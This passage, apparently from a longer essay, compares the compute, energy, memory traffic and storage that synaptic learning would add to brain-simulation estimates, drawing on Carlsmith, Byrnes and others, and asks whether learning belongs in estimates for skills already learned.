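The ninefold increase is probably too high if synapses resemble artificial networks, because in those networks only the addition to the stored weight clearly needs a finer format or a substitute such as random rounding. The row with a single 32-bit operation is closer to this case. The row above it would apply if 16-bit weights with random rounding are enough.

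Precision changes the result by less than a factor of 10 in all of these cases. Updating hidden variables continuously changes it by a factor of 1,000, even with 8-bit operations. Update frequency is therefore a much larger source of uncertainty than precision.

### What the bits cost on a chip

Weighting operations by their bits assumes that a 32-bit operation uses four times as much of a chip's capacity as an 8-bit one. The difference seems to be larger on real chips. According to figures that Byrnes quotes, graphics chips from around 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second in matrix multiplications. The RTX 4090's speed of 8.3 × 10¹³ is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and is 12 times lower than that.

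At these speeds, the signalling operations in the example would take 0.1 seconds of chip time for every second of activity, and the two 32-bit learning operations would take 2.4 seconds. Measured in chip time, learning then multiplies the total by 25 instead of 9. Part of the difference in speed is unrelated to precision, because the faster figure comes from circuits built only for matrix multiplication. But halving the number of bits can more than double the speed even when both formats use such circuits. On NVIDIA's GB300 chips, 4-bit multiplications can run three times as fast as 8-bit ones.

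Energy is harder to compare, but the number of steps in a multiplication gives a rough idea. A simple circuit multiplies every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other, as in long multiplication. Counting the leading 1, the mantissa has 4 bits in FP8 (E4M3) and 24 in FP32. Multiplying two mantissas therefore takes 4 × 4 = 16 one-bit products in FP8 and 24 × 24 = 576 in FP32, or 36 times as many. The work of adding two mantissas grows only in proportion to their length, here by a factor of 6.

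If energy scales with these counts, two 32-bit learning operations would raise the energy for arithmetic to 13 times that for signalling when all three operations are additions, and to 73 times when all are multiplications. Both ratios are larger than 9. The calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores the exponents and many details of real circuits. It also doesn't apply to a brain, where currents from many synapses add up in the receiving cell without a digital adder.

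Moving the numbers may require more hardware than calculating with them. If learning reads and rewrites a 16-byte record for each of 10¹⁴ synapses once per second, it moves 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second. Each graphics chip in Byrnes's comparison can move about 10¹² bytes per second to or from memory, so the traffic would occupy 3,200 chips, while the arithmetic needs two or three. Signalling requires reading only a 4-bit strength for each synapse, which would occupy 50 chips at the same rate. Computers that train networks avoid much of this traffic by using each weight for many examples before fetching the next one. A computer that imitated a single brain synapse by synapse could not do this, because a brain has one stream of experience.

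### Fifty terabytes or 1,600

Storage grows with precision too. The table assumes 10¹⁴ synapses and a separate record for each.

| Stored for each synapse | Terabytes |
|---|---|
| 4-bit strength | 50 |
| 8-bit hidden state | 100 |
| Twelve linked variables, 46 to 62 bits | 575 to 775 |
| All-BF16 training, 8 bytes | 800 |
| All-FP32 training, 16 bytes | 1,600 |

The memory in the first row would be enough for a computer that only ran the network, but one that trained it entirely in FP32 would need the memory in the last row. With 16 gigabytes per machine, as in Byrnes's example, the 4-bit strengths would fill about 3,100 machines, and the full training records would fill 100,000.

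Estimates in FLOP/s don't show this difference. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, and he warns against inferring from his figures alone which machines could match a brain. This simplification affects learning more than signalling, because learning may add only a few operations per spike but needs a lasting record of what has changed.

A brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all of its synaptic weights, which was more than he had. The program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. This works as long as a rule can reproduce every connection. Once learning has changed each synapse differently, the program has to store the new weights or lose what the network learned.

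Byrnes would object that these totals are far too high, because a program doesn't need a separate record for each synapse if most of them store almost no useful information. His figure of 100 gigabytes is 500 times smaller than even the total for 4-bit strengths. He may well be right about a brain that has finished learning and been compressed. But his own correction makes the objection less convincing for a brain that is still learning, because a hypothesis that is useless today may turn out to be right next year.

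### Does a finished skill need learning?

Someone who knows how to tie their shoes can do so without learning anything new. Many tasks also end before slow changes in synapses could have any effect. It therefore seems wrong to include plasticity in the computation these tasks require, just as no one includes the backward pass in the compute needed to run a trained language model.

Carlsmith accepts this for individual tasks. He replies that learning a new task, sometimes over months or years, is itself something a brain can do, so an estimate that claims to cover everything a brain can do has to include it. This follows from how broad his question is, and someone with a narrower question can reasonably leave learning out. The practical case for including it is stronger when the aim is to judge what it would take to replace a person in a job. Byrnes thinks that people's main advantage over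 AI lies more in working out how to do a task they have never done before than in already knowing how to do one.

The boundary is less clear than the shoelace example suggests. Some synapses change strength for up to a few seconds after spikes, and this short-term plasticity may help hold information in mind during a task. It would belong in the estimate even for a skill that has already been learned. A network with fixed synapses may also keep short-term memories in its firing patterns, which spike-based estimates already count.

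Computers can also avoid repeating the computation for learning by learning once and copying the result. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and uses about 10¹⁰ to classify an image, so training took as much computation as a billion classifications. People can't copy their synapses, so each person has to learn separately. Byrnes estimates that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year's work as an engineer, because the brain runs for 20 years. For AI, he cites an estimate that the same ratio is several hundred million.

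When a company runs many copies of a finished system, the compute estimate for each copy should leave out learning, and training should be counted separately. The estimate should include learning if the system has to keep learning on the job, even if it doesn't learn continuously. A computer could record its experience during the day and train on it at night or on another machine, but the training would still take compute.

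Removing learning from an estimate may also take more than subtracting the allowance for plasticity. Marblestone suggests that the brain may need many of its neurons and synapses only to find good solutions while it learns, and that much less computation might be enough to approximate what it has learned. He adds that the hard part, which requires so many neurons, may be learning continuously from experience. If so, the 10¹⁴ synapses that estimates count under signalling are needed partly for learning. An estimate for a skill already learned could then be well below 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, even at one spike per second and one FLOP per spike.
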